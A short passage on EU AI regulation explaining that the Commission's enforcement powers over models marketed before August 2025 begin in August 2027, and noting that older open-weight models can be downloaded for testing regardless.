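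An access law also has to specify how it treats models already in use when it takes effect. The Commission's enforcement powers over models on the market before August 2025 begin only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The delay makes little difference to testing older models with published weights, since the Commission can already download them.
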